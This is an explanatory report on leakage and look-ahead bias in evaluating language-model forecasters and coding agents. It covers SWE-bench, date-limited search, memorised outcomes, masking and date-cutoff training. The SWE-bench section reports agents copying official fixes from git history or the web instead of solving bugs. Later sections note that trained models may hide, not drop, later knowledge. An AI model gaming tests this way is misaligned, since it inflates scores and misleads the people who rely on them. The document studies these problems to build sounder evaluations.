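Suppose a tenant sues a landlord over repairs and wins. The judgment may describe the tenant's three unanswered letters in detail and leave out the tenant's late rent, which the court considered irrelevant. A model could infer the winner from that choice of facts, even though no sentence states it. Checking dates would not expose this leak, because the letters existed before the trial. The leak in the breast-cancer contest was similar, since it came from how someone chose the patients. A fairer test would use what both sides filed before the ruling.

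Case reports in medical journals have the same weakness when researchers use them to test diagnosis, because doctors write them after they know the diagnosis. If a patient's fever turned out to be malaria, the report will probably mention a recent trip to the tropics near the beginning. It may leave out a new medicine, a sick child at home and the many normal test results that the doctors had to consider. A model that answers "malaria" can diagnose from facts an expert has selected, which is easier than finding those facts in an emergency-room record.

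Discharge notes are riskier still, because they also describe the treatment. An evaluator who deletes the final diagnosis may leave in a course of malaria drugs, which identifies the disease almost as clearly. Deleting the drugs too could leave a telltale gap, as deleting the pneumonia codes did in the 2008 contest. For a decision at admission, it is safer to leave out the whole discharge note and use only the notes that staff had filed by then.

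### Coding tests that contained the fix

The best measurements come from software, where researchers can remove the answer and run the same test again. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks built from real bugs in public software projects. A coding agent, a language model that can run commands, receives a description of the bug and the project's code from before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see.

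The projects use Git, a program that stores every past version of the code. Many of the test environments contained the repair itself and later versions, as well as the versions from before the repair. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that an agent could find the answer with ordinary commands for viewing a project's history.

In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a check of how often submitted solutions contained the official fix word for word, ignoring comments. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, the average was 6.7%. One submission reached 78.7%, and no other exceeded 13%. The outlier was a file with 2,236 answers, most of them probably official fixes that someone had included by mistake. Its rate on the 500 relevant tasks was 3.2%. The low rates are only mildly reassuring, because an agent can copy a fix and reword it. A short fix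 may also match by coincidence.

Removing the answer gives better evidence. The table shows results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. The first row comes from *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, and the others come from *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's analysis for Cursor, which makes coding software and the Composer model.

| Model | What the researchers closed off | Score before | Score after |
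|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | later project history | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | project history and most web access | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | project history and most web access | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Jain also had a language model read the records of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 Max. The language model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In most of these cases, the agent had found the fix on the public web, not in the project's history.

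Those successes make up about 55% of all the tasks, yet blocking access to the history and the web lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could evidently have passed many of these tasks without looking up the fix, so it relied on the fix, in the sense defined earlier, much less often than it retrieved it. Even the 14 points may overstate this reliance, since an agent can also use the web legitimately, for example to read a software manual.

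How much an agent gains also depends on its instructions. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that telling two Qwen models to inspect the history raised their scores by about 17% and 21% compared with the cleaned environment. Differences in set-up may also explain why Jain found a drop of less than one point for Opus 4.6, while the other study found a drop of nearly seven points despite closing off less.

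Some cues in these environments indicated that a fix existed without containing it. One task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and began searching for the fix.

Partial cleaning can easily leave later history behind. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the program preparing one multilingual version of the tests removed later history only from Python projects. For the others, it cut the link to the online copy but left the local history intact. After a full cleanup, none of eight models scored higher than before, and the largest drop was 8 points.

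*XRepoSkill* (2026) uses a simpler method. It restores the old version of the code, deletes the entire history and runs the agent without network access. SWE-bench has since removed later history from its own environments, according to Jain. But in September 2026 *XRepoSkill* reported that the official SWE-bench Pro environments still had both the history and network access, so their scores are not comparable with scores from environments that have neither.

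Sealing the environment does not affect what a model has memorized. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that leading models could reproduce fixes or task details from training, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found signs of memorization in more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks for every model it tested.

### Web search limited by date

Researchers often test forecasting with a backtest, which asks a model to predict past events as if from an earlier date, called the as-of date. Many of these models can search the web, so researchers tell the search engine to return only pages from before the as-of date. This restriction has long been unreliable. Lewandowski (2004), in *Date restricted queries in web search engines*, tested date restriction on Google, Teoma and Yahoo and found that it did not work properly on any of them.

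Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give several reasons why limiting a search by date still fails to keep out later information. Publishers update pages without changing the date, old articles appear beside new comments and sidebars, and the search engine may not have a record of when a page first went online. In one example, a search for "Nihon Hidankyo" limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October.

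Search results can reveal later events even when every page predates them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. These pages probably ranked so highly because the search engine was built after the pandemic, although Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they can only hypothesise this. The text of the pages may give no hint of the pandemic, and checking each page's date would miss the leak, as it would with the court's choice of facts.

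Discarding every page that mentions later events can make the test too easy. Suppose an article from March predicted that a merger would fail, and its publisher rewrote it in June after the merger went through. A forecaster in March would have read the misleading prediction, but the model never sees it if the filter removes the article. An archive of pages as they stood at the time is a better solution. To avoid hindsight in the search ranking as well, Paleka and colleagues suggest simple word matching or an older search model, though they expect either to find less useful pages.

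The question given to the model can also contain a cue. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and in 2025 a researcher chose that question for a backtest because its answer was known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died. A model that knows the date of the test can infer the answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

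Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can give away their answers. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. The dataset also includes altered versions of its questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues still got more than 80% accuracy on its yes-or-no questions with weak classifiers that relied on such shortcuts.

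A developer's standing instructions to a model can also contain hindsight cues. According to a report that Paleka and colleagues cite, the instructions for Anthropic's Claude chatbot in 2025 named the US president who took office that January, although the model's stated knowledge cutoff was November 2024. If someone had backtested the chatbot on the election, its instructions would have included the result.

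Many published tests offer little assurance on these points. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading systems based on language models, found that 50 of 80 systems were reported to split their data consistently by time. Even a consistent split of the price data would not stop a system from reading a news article that someone edited later.

### Dating and weighing each claim

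A leaked page matters only if it affects the forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, propose estimating this effect from the model's rationale. They split the rationale into single factual claims, find the earliest date the public could have known each one, and mark a claim as leaked if that date is after the as-of date. Then they estimate how much each claim contributed to the prediction.

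For the last step they use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Imagine revealing the claims to the model one at a time and recording how much each new claim changes its prediction score. The change depends on what the model has already seen, so the Shapley value of a claim is its average effect over every possible order. For claim $i$ out of $n$, it is

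$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[v(B_\pi + i) - v(B_\pi)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ possible orders $\pi$, and $B_\pi$ is the set of claims that come before claim $i$ in that order. The score $v(B_\pi)$, measured from a baseline, is what the model gets when it sees only those earlier claims, and $v(B_\pi + i)$ is what it gets once claim $i$ joins them.

Suppose two claims each reveal the outcome, and either one alone raises the score from 0 to 1. Deleting one of them from the full rationale leaves the score at 1, just as blanking one of the two collections fields had no effect in the loan model. But each claim comes before the other in half of the orders and raises the score by 1 in those, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Shapley values can therefore detect duplicate cues that deleting one claim at a time would miss, provided that the model has written them down.

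The final measure, which can be called the leaked weight, is the share of the total influence that belongs to leaked claims:

$$\text{leaked weight} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ leaked and 0 otherwise. Calculating this exactly requires a prediction for each of the $2^n$ possible sets of claims. Zhang and colleagues do so for rationales with up to eight claims and sample at most 1,200 sets for longer ones.

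One example is the question of whether Elon Musk will face sanctions for his tweet about buying out Tesla, with an as-of date of 1 September 2018. The model's rationale contained seven claims. Three described events from August, such as the tweet. Another three concerned Musk's settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The model dated the settlement to late August, but it came on 29 September. The last claim was that Musk had to pay a $20 million fine, which answers the question. The leaked weight was 46%, and the claim about the fine had the largest Shapley value. An audit using the model's dates would have missed the three claims about the settlement.

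### How much came through search

Zhang and colleagues tested three language models on 2,769 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The outcomes of 827 questions came after every model's training cutoff, so no model could have memorised them. The table shows the leaked weight on those 827 questions. TimeSPEC is the researchers' own filtering method.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
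|---|---|---|---|
| the as-of date, no search | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| search limited by date | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| search limited by date, with TimeSPEC | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

The researchers attribute the small figures in the first row to invented claims that happened to have late dates. They conclude that the leaks in the second row came from the retrieved documents, and they blame unreliable publication dates and later edits to pages, citing a study of date-filtered search by El Lahib and colleagues (2026).

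That explanation probably accounts for much of the increase, but the audit may also overstate the increase. A claim based on a search result tends to be specific and recent, so the audit has to look up its date and may find only an article later than the one the model read. The audit also treats a vague date such as "2023" as 31 December 2023, so it would mark a claim about "2023" as leaked in a forecast made that June, even if the event happened in March. The near-zero figures without search do not rule out such errors, because those rationales may contain fewer claims of this kind.

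The other 1,942 questions had outcomes from before the training cutoffs, so the models' memory could contribute too. Adding search raised the leaked weight on these questions from 5.2% to 13.1% for Qwen, from 2.7% to 8.9% for Kimi and from 1.0% to 4.7% for Claude.

### Filtering and its cost

TimeSPEC applies the same kind of check while the model is making its forecast:

1. The model searches with a date limit and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
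2. A second step splits the draft into claims, looks up doubtful dates and discards the claims that are too late.
3. If it discarded any, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check.
4. The model makes its final forecast from only the question and the claims that passed.

On the older questions, this reduced the leaked weight that came from search to 1.8% for Qwen, 1.0% for Kimi and 0.8% for Claude. Accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points, respectively. Accuracy here is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast probability, so a model that always answered 50% would score 75%. Scores with search were between 84% and 88%, so Qwen lost a noticeable part of its lead over that baseline, while the other two lost little.

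The leaked weights are low partly because the filter sorts and dates claims in much the same way as the audit used to evaluate it. A cue that the audit cannot detect would probably pass the filter too.

The loss in performance also varied with the task. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen on three more tasks: ranking stocks by their returns over the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, estimating basketball players' salaries, and predicting US Supreme Court rulings. In the table, each score is out of 1 and the leaked weight is in brackets. Random stock rankings would score 0.5 on average.

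| Task | No search | Search limited by date | With TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| stocks | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| salaries | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
| court rulings | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

In one stock-ranking example, the model with search had to rank five healthcare companies as of 1 December 2019. It got the order right, with the vaccine maker Moderna first. All eight claims in its rationale contained leaked information, and the retrieved material included share prices up to December 2020.

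A high leaked weight does not always come with a much better score. For the court rulings, search nearly tripled the leaked weight but raised the score by only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier rulings and the text of the law already give the model most of the information it needs.

For stocks, the researchers argue that the lower score under TimeSPEC is "not a cost but a correction". This is fair in principle, since nobody in December 2019 could have known about the pandemic. But the filter may also discard legitimate evidence with a doubtful date, so the size of the drop doesn't show exactly how much hindsight had helped. The filter may also miss some hindsight. When the researchers used a weaker filter on the healthcare example, a leaked weight of 30.5% remained and the model swapped only the bottom two companies.

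### Training a model to leave out later evidence

Filtering needs extra searches and model runs for every forecast. Zhang and Stadie (*TEMPO*, May 2026) instead try to train a model to use only evidence from before the as-of date. They argue that erasing knowledge would not work, because the same fact can be legitimate for one as-of date and off limits for another.

During training, the model writes several answers to each question, each with a list of dated claims, and a checking program counts the claims that are too late, or "leaked". If any answer contains a leaked claim, the training rewards every answer in the group only for avoiding leaks. An answer with $k$ leaked claims gets a reward of $e^{-0.5k}$, which is 1 for none and about 0.61 for one. The training rewards accuracy only when the whole group is free of leaks, with adjustments to discourage answers that avoid leaks by giving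 hardly any evidence. Zhang and Stadie use two separate rewards because differences in accuracy would outweigh the penalty for leaks in a combined score.

Training two Qwen models with TEMPO on the same three kinds of task reduced the share of leaked claims, this time not weighted by influence, from between 2.1% and 12.7% to between 0.6% and 3.7%. TimeSPEC had fewer leaks than TEMPO in five of the six combinations of model and task, and each method was more accurate in three. TEMPO's main advantage is that the trained model needs only one run per forecast, with no searches. But it works only on models whose internal parameters users can change, and it requires suitable dated examples for each task.

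In the same experiments, adding date-limited search lowered the newer Qwen model's share of leaked claims from 12.7% to 6.8% on stocks and from 11.9% to 3.7% on salaries. In the earlier study, however, search raised the leaked weight on both tasks. The two studies measure leakage differently, so their results are not directly comparable, but retrieved documents may sometimes replace outcomes memorized in training in a rationale instead of adding to them.

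Zhang and Stadie also tested the untrained models on events from after February 2026, which neither model could have memorised. The untrained models scored 0.476 and 0.497 on stocks, about the same as random ranking, while the TEMPO-trained models scored 0.625 and 0.630 on the pandemic period. The researchers take the difference as evidence that the trained models forecast from valid information. But the markets in the two periods were very different, and the training penalises only the late claims that a model writes down, so a model could learn not to mention the pandemic and still rank Moderna first because of it.

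## Outcomes a language model remembers from its training

A language model can reproduce the outcome of a case from its training data even if nobody gives it a document about the case. On 28 July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B whether the shares went up or down on 29 July, giving it only the company's name and ticker symbol and the date. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

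That question contained only permitted information, but the answer came from the model's training text, which ran to December 2023 and almost certainly included reports of the surge. Finance researchers call this fault look-ahead bias. If someone backtests the model on the Kodak news, a forecast may be correct only because the model memorized the outcome.

The example proves that the memory exists, but not that a forecast would rely on it. The headline was "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", and someone who didn't know what happened the next day would probably also have called it good news.

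An auditor cannot test for reliance on remembered outcomes by blanking an input, because the information is in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. The same parameters also contain legitimate background, such as what Kodak makes. The ideal comparison would be with the same model trained only on text from before the as-of date, but such a model usually doesn't exist.

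Recall of this kind distorts backtests but not live forecasts, because the outcome of a live forecast does not exist yet.

### How much models remember

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled economic figures when given only the name of each figure and a date. Its answers for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before its training cutoff of October 2023, and by 0.26 points for later months. When they gave it a day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* without the date, it named the right month and year 90.4% of the time before the cutoff and 20.7% after it.

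The model recalled month-end share prices for Meta, a heavily reported company, with an average error of 0.37%, but for companies in the smallest size group the error was 24.7%.

A model may remember an outcome even when a question fails to draw it out. For months before its training cutoff, GPT-4o got the direction of Apple's monthly stock price changes right 72.6% of the time without help, and 83.9% when the question included the previous two months' prices. With the same help, it was right about 56% of the time for months after the cutoff, but there were only about ten of those.

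Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. An analyst extracting company names from an old document would give the same answer either way. Hindsight could change a rating of the tone of a 2007 article about housing, because a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may read the article as more negative than a reader in 2007 would have. Even listing the risks in a 2007 earnings call requires judging what counts as a risk, and later events can influence that judgement.

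### A test based on recall

Gao and colleagues first drafted their test in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. It compares a model's forecasts with how strongly it recalls each outcome. For share prices, it works as follows:

1. The model reads a headline and says whether the news is good, neutral or bad for the share price. The researchers score this forecast as 1, 0 or −1.
2. In a separate question, the model receives only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the outcome. It must answer "up", "down" or "unknown".
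3. The researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each answer. Lookahead Propensity, or LAP, is $P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$, so it is near 1 when the model commits to a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown".
4. They check whether the recalled direction, $P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down})$, predicts what really happened.
5. They test whether forecasts are more closely related to outcomes when LAP is high.
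6. They repeat the analysis on outcomes from after the training cutoff.

The fifth step uses this regression:

$$r_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varphi F_{i,t} + \eta\,\text{LAP}_{i,t+1} + \delta\,(F_{i,t} \times \text{LAP}_{i,t+1}) + u_{i,t+1}$$

Here $r$ is the next day's return on company $i$'s shares and $F$ is the forecast. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_t$ allow for differences in average return between companies and between days, and $u$ is the error. The important coefficient is $\delta$, on the interaction between the forecast and LAP. If $\delta$ is positive, a given forecast is associated with a larger return when the model recalls the outcome more strongly. Gao and colleagues treat this as a sign of contamination.

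They ran the test on 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. Without LAP in the regression, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a next-day return 0.209 percentage points higher. With LAP included, the effect was 0.141 points when LAP was 0 and 0.303 points when it was 1. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP raised the forecast's effect by 0.067 points, about 32% of the 0.209-point estimate.

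A second application used 106,994 earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending, as a share of their assets, two quarters later. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP raised the forecast's effect by about 12% of its standalone value, which only just reached statistical significance ($t = 2.01$). The model rarely recalled these less-reported figures. Their average LAP was 0.028, compared with 0.414 for share prices.

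The strongest evidence that LAP measures memory is that it drops after the training cutoff. For share prices in 2024, the highest LAP among 7,806 questions was below 0.0001. Before the cutoff, the recalled direction also predicted returns in the half of cases with higher LAP but not in the other half.

Both interactions lost their significance after the cutoff, as they should if memory caused them. This is weak evidence, because LAP varied too little after the cutoff to estimate an interaction reliably. The recalled direction also predicted capital spending after the cutoff ($t = 2.98$), when the model could not have memorised the outcome, which casts some doubt on the method. That regression adjusted for industry but not for individual company, so tiny differences in the model's probabilities may have reflected differences between kinds of company.

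### Other explanations, and the size of the bias

*Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026), a commentary on an earlier draft, points out that LAP may also measure prominence. Models recall large companies and dramatic events best. Average LAP for share prices peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic caused wide swings in the market. In such a year, correctly telling good news from bad is associated with larger returns even if the model remembers nothing.

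He suggests comparing cases of similar prominence and repeating the test with the wrong company or date in the recall question. Gao and colleagues reply in their revision that an effect of prominence should partly persist after the cutoff. This isn't convincing, because LAP varied too little after the cutoff to reveal such an effect. They did show that the interaction for share prices stayed the same when they controlled for the model's confidence in its forecast.

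The recall question also differs from the forecasting question. A model may recall an outcome when asked directly but not use it in its forecast. It may also fail to recall an outcome from the date alone but remember it when the forecasting question includes a headline.

Even if memory is the cause, the test gives only the sign of the bias and not its size. Gao and colleagues describe a contaminated forecast as

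$$\hat{\mu} = \mu + \gamma L \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the best forecast from legitimate information and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. $L$ is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, which LAP approximates, and $\gamma$ is how far it uses that memory in its forecasts. The test can indicate that $\gamma$ is above zero, but it does not estimate it.

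The interaction can also rise and then fall as contamination increases. Suppose the model has fully memorised some outcomes, and the predictable and unpredictable parts of the outcome vary equally. If the model makes no use of its memory ($\gamma = 0$), a forecast one unit higher corresponds to an outcome one unit higher on average. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it corresponds to an outcome 1.2 units higher. At $\gamma = 1$, the forecast equals the outcome, so the difference returns to one unit. As He points out, perfect recall can therefore leave the interaction at zero. The revised paper excludes that case by assumption, so a negative result does not rule out that a model used memorised outcomes.

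### Telling the model to ignore later events

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew at the as-of date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked about US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They put this instruction in the system message (the developer's standing instructions), in the user message with the question, or in both. The table shows how often the model's answers fell on the correct side of 2.5%.

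| Place of the instruction | Correct, 1990–2010 | Correct, 2011–2023 | Refusals, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| system message | 97.6% | 98.0% | 1 of 51 |
| user message | 98.8% | 66.7% | 32 of 50 |
| both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 38 of 51 |

The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system message. The 98.0% score is far too high for real forecasting, since the model scored only 40% on quarters after its actual cutoff. In the other two versions, the model mostly refused to answer, which prevents recall but doesn't produce a forecast.

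In another experiment, researchers asked the model for the S&P 500 share index's value on a given day and told it to use nothing from after the previous day. Its answers were off by 0.81% on average. That small error is weak evidence of recall, because the index usually moves by less than 1% in a day, so repeating the previous day's value would do about as well. But the model also got the direction of the change right 69.6% of the time, compared with 42.2% for days after its actual training cutoff. Without the instruction it was right 80.6% of the time, so the instruction may have reduced recall but did not prevent it.

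Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that answers produced under such an instruction cannot establish what the model would have forecast without the later knowledge. A correct answer may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may be a real forecasting error or an imitation of a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. The proof applies when no further assumptions are made. In practice, a score of 98.0% is good evidence that the instruction failed, but a lower score would not be good evidence that it worked.

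The same objection applies to training a model to forget, if outsiders can see only its answers. The model may have lost the information, or it may only have learned not to show it. This is also the main doubt about TEMPO's training against late claims.

Some newer methods intervene while the model is producing its answer. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy) adjusts a large model's output probabilities using two small models, one trained on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) searches for a prompt that activates a model's memory of past outcomes, then uses that prompt to suppress the memory. Both methods take much less computation than retraining a large model, but they leave its parameters unchanged, so a user still has to show that remembered outcomes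 no longer affect its answers.

### Masking names and dates

Researchers can also hide which company and period a text concerns. In *Entity Neutering* (2025), Engelberg and colleagues have a language model mask identifying terms and paraphrase the text repeatedly until a separate model can no longer name the company. According to an abstract published by the Universidad de Chile, they did this to more than 500,000 financial news articles, and ChatGPT and other models then identified the company no more often than chance. Tone ratings of the original and masked articles agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well.

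Lopez-Lira and colleagues got much worse results when they applied the same approach to chief executives' opening statements in earnings calls, all from before the cutoff.

| Companies | Company identified | Quarter and year identified |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 93.2% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 1.4% |
| largest third | 65.8% | 8.1% |
| middle third | 40.8% | 7.3% |
| smallest third | 30.9% | 5.8% |

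In one case, GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a text that had placeholders for every name, number and place. The text still mentioned design centres, a retail network and a "change in the tax laws", which presumably helped.

The length of the text probably explains much of the disagreement with Engelberg and colleagues. Given single masked headlines, GPT-4o identified at most 7.5% of the companies in any size group. It reached that figure for the largest companies, where always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. Masking therefore worked fairly well on short texts. Longer texts contain more clues, and groups of at least ten masked headlines about one company in one month were enough to identify the seven biggest technology companies 70% of the time.

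A model can also identify the company without recalling the outcome. GPT-4o identified the company in every Microsoft call but almost never the quarter, so in nearly all cases it could not have recalled what happened next. Information from its training that Microsoft did well over the whole period could still have influenced it.

Masking also removes legitimate information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees. This is a bad sign for a failing retailer but may be sensible cost-cutting for a profitable technology company. The two announcements look the same once the name and number are masked.

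They tested this on earnings calls from after the training cutoff, where recalling the outcome could not help. GPT-4o-mini estimated the risk that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. Its estimates predicted downgrades better from the original text than from masked text. The researchers attribute about 41% of this difference to missing or different evidence and about 59% to the model reading the same passages differently.

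Wu and colleagues also looked for look-ahead bias in calls from the year before the cutoff and found little sign of it. This was a weak test because the downgrades could come up to twelve months after each call. For calls late in that year, most of the outcome period fell after the cutoff, and the model could not have memorised downgrades that happened then.

They report that Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between results from original and masked text as an upper bound on look-ahead bias, and they object that some of the difference comes from lost information. This objection does not refute the bound, because if masking removes useful information along with the bias, the difference overstates the bias and is still an upper bound on it.

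The bound fails if the model still uses some of its memory after masking, as the earnings-call results suggest it can, or if masking improves the forecasts for some other reason. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, found that forecasts from masked headlines did better than those from the originals during the training period. They suggest that general knowledge of a company can interfere with a model's assessment of the headline. When masked headlines do better, the difference has the wrong sign and gives no useful bound on the bias.

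### Models trained only on text up to a date

The cleanest remedy is to use a model that was not trained on the later text. Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve small models from scratch for *DATEDGPT*, first posted in March 2026, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

They chose each model's training pages by the date a crawler copied them from the web, not the date someone wrote them. This choice follows the storage-time rule.

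Teaching the models to follow instructions was harder, because the usual examples come from people or recent models and can reflect later events. Yan and colleagues had a 2026 language model turn each year's pages into questions and answers. A program then rejected any that used words not on the source page, apart from common connecting words. This blocks new facts, but recent models still selected which pages and facts to use, so a little hindsight may remain.

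The Point-in-Time models by Kelly and colleagues, a related series, have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 1 trillion tokens filtered by date. Yan and colleagues tested both series on the same 61,290 cases of company news from 2014 to 2024. In the early-vintage test, the model from the previous year rated each headline, so its training data could not have included the outcome. In the latest-vintage test, the 2024 model rated all of them. The table shows the change in next-day return, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), associated with a one-standard-deviation change in the ratings. It also shows the Sharpe ratio, which is a trading strategy's return divided by its volatility.

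| Model | Return, early vintage | Return, latest vintage | Sharpe, early | Sharpe, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| Point-in-Time, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| Point-in-Time, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

The latest vintage did better in every row. A third and weaker series, ChronoGPT, did not show a consistent pattern.

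Yan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points for the instruction-tuned DatedGPT. They get it from a regression of returns on the early rating $s^f$ and the difference between the latest rating $s^b$ and the early one:

$$\beta_1 s^f + \beta_2 (s^b - s^f) = (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\, s^f + \beta_2 s^b$$

The premium is based on $\beta_2$, which measures what the latest model's rating adds once the early model's rating is known. A positive premium is not in itself evidence of hindsight, because two analysts without hindsight would also add to each other's forecasts if they made different mistakes. A better control would run the same regression with two models that were both trained without the later text.

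The simple gap of 4.7 basis points, about 17% of the early vintage's figure, is a better guide to how much the later training text helped. Some of the gap may come from general improvement, since the average score on standard language tests rose from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 model. Yan and colleagues think better data is an unlikely explanation, because they trained every DatedGPT model on a similar amount of text and the early-vintage Point-in-Time results were stable after 2014.

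The main limitation is that the models are weak. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four choices per question, the instruction-tuned 2024 model scored 23.7%, no better than guessing. Yan and colleagues do not offer their models as replacements for leading ones. A larger model may have memorised far more outcomes, so the gap between two small models does not measure the larger model's bias.

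### Waiting for the outcome

Researchers who need to test a leading model can use events from after its training cutoff. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan argue in *Large Language Models* (2024) that economists can manage training leakage through their choice of model and research design. The strictest design is to ask about events that have not happened yet or figures that nobody has published. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) has models estimate economic indicators before their official release. This also prevents leaks through web search, because no page can contain a result that is not yet public.

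The drawback of testing a model on outcomes from after its training cutoff is that researchers have to wait for them. Gao and colleagues note that the period after a popular model's cutoff is usually short, which leaves few outcomes to test it on. When a developer releases a model with a later cutoff, researchers have to start collecting outcomes again.

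## Whether forecast scores can reveal how much leaked

Researchers who can't wait for new outcomes often look for signs of memory in scores they already have. They compare a model's forecasts of events from before its training cutoff with its forecasts of later events. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. A model cannot have memorised an outcome from after its training cutoff.
2. The model forecasts outcomes from before the cutoff better than outcomes from after it.
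3. The difference is therefore the amount that memorised outcomes added to the earlier score.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that a model with no memorised outcomes would have done equally well in both periods. Zhang and Stadie (2026) argue in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this is false. A model legitimately has more information about times near its cutoff, because its training text covers recent years more densely and becomes outdated after the cutoff. A model trained on text up to December 2025 has better information for forecasting January 2026 than for forecasting the following autumn, so its forecasts will get worse with time even if it never memorised an outcome.

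The questions may also differ between the periods. Suppose a company shut down in 2024. Paleka and colleagues point out that a researcher who later writes questions from news reports will find little about that company in 2025, although people in 2024 could reasonably have asked many questions about its future.

### A gap with no leakage

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, $(P-Y)^2$, where $P$ is the forecast probability and $Y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

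Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and forecasting sites. To adjust for question difficulty, they subtracted the model's Brier score from that of the crowd's forecast, which was recorded before the outcome was known. A positive result means the model beat the crowd.

The analysis used only questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after the model's documented cutoff, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. If the documented cutoffs are correct, no model could have memorised any of the outcomes. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the standard argument would have concluded that outcomes had leaked to all four.

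The exception was MiniMax-M3, which had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period. When the researchers limited all five models to that period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap evidently depended on the length of the test period.

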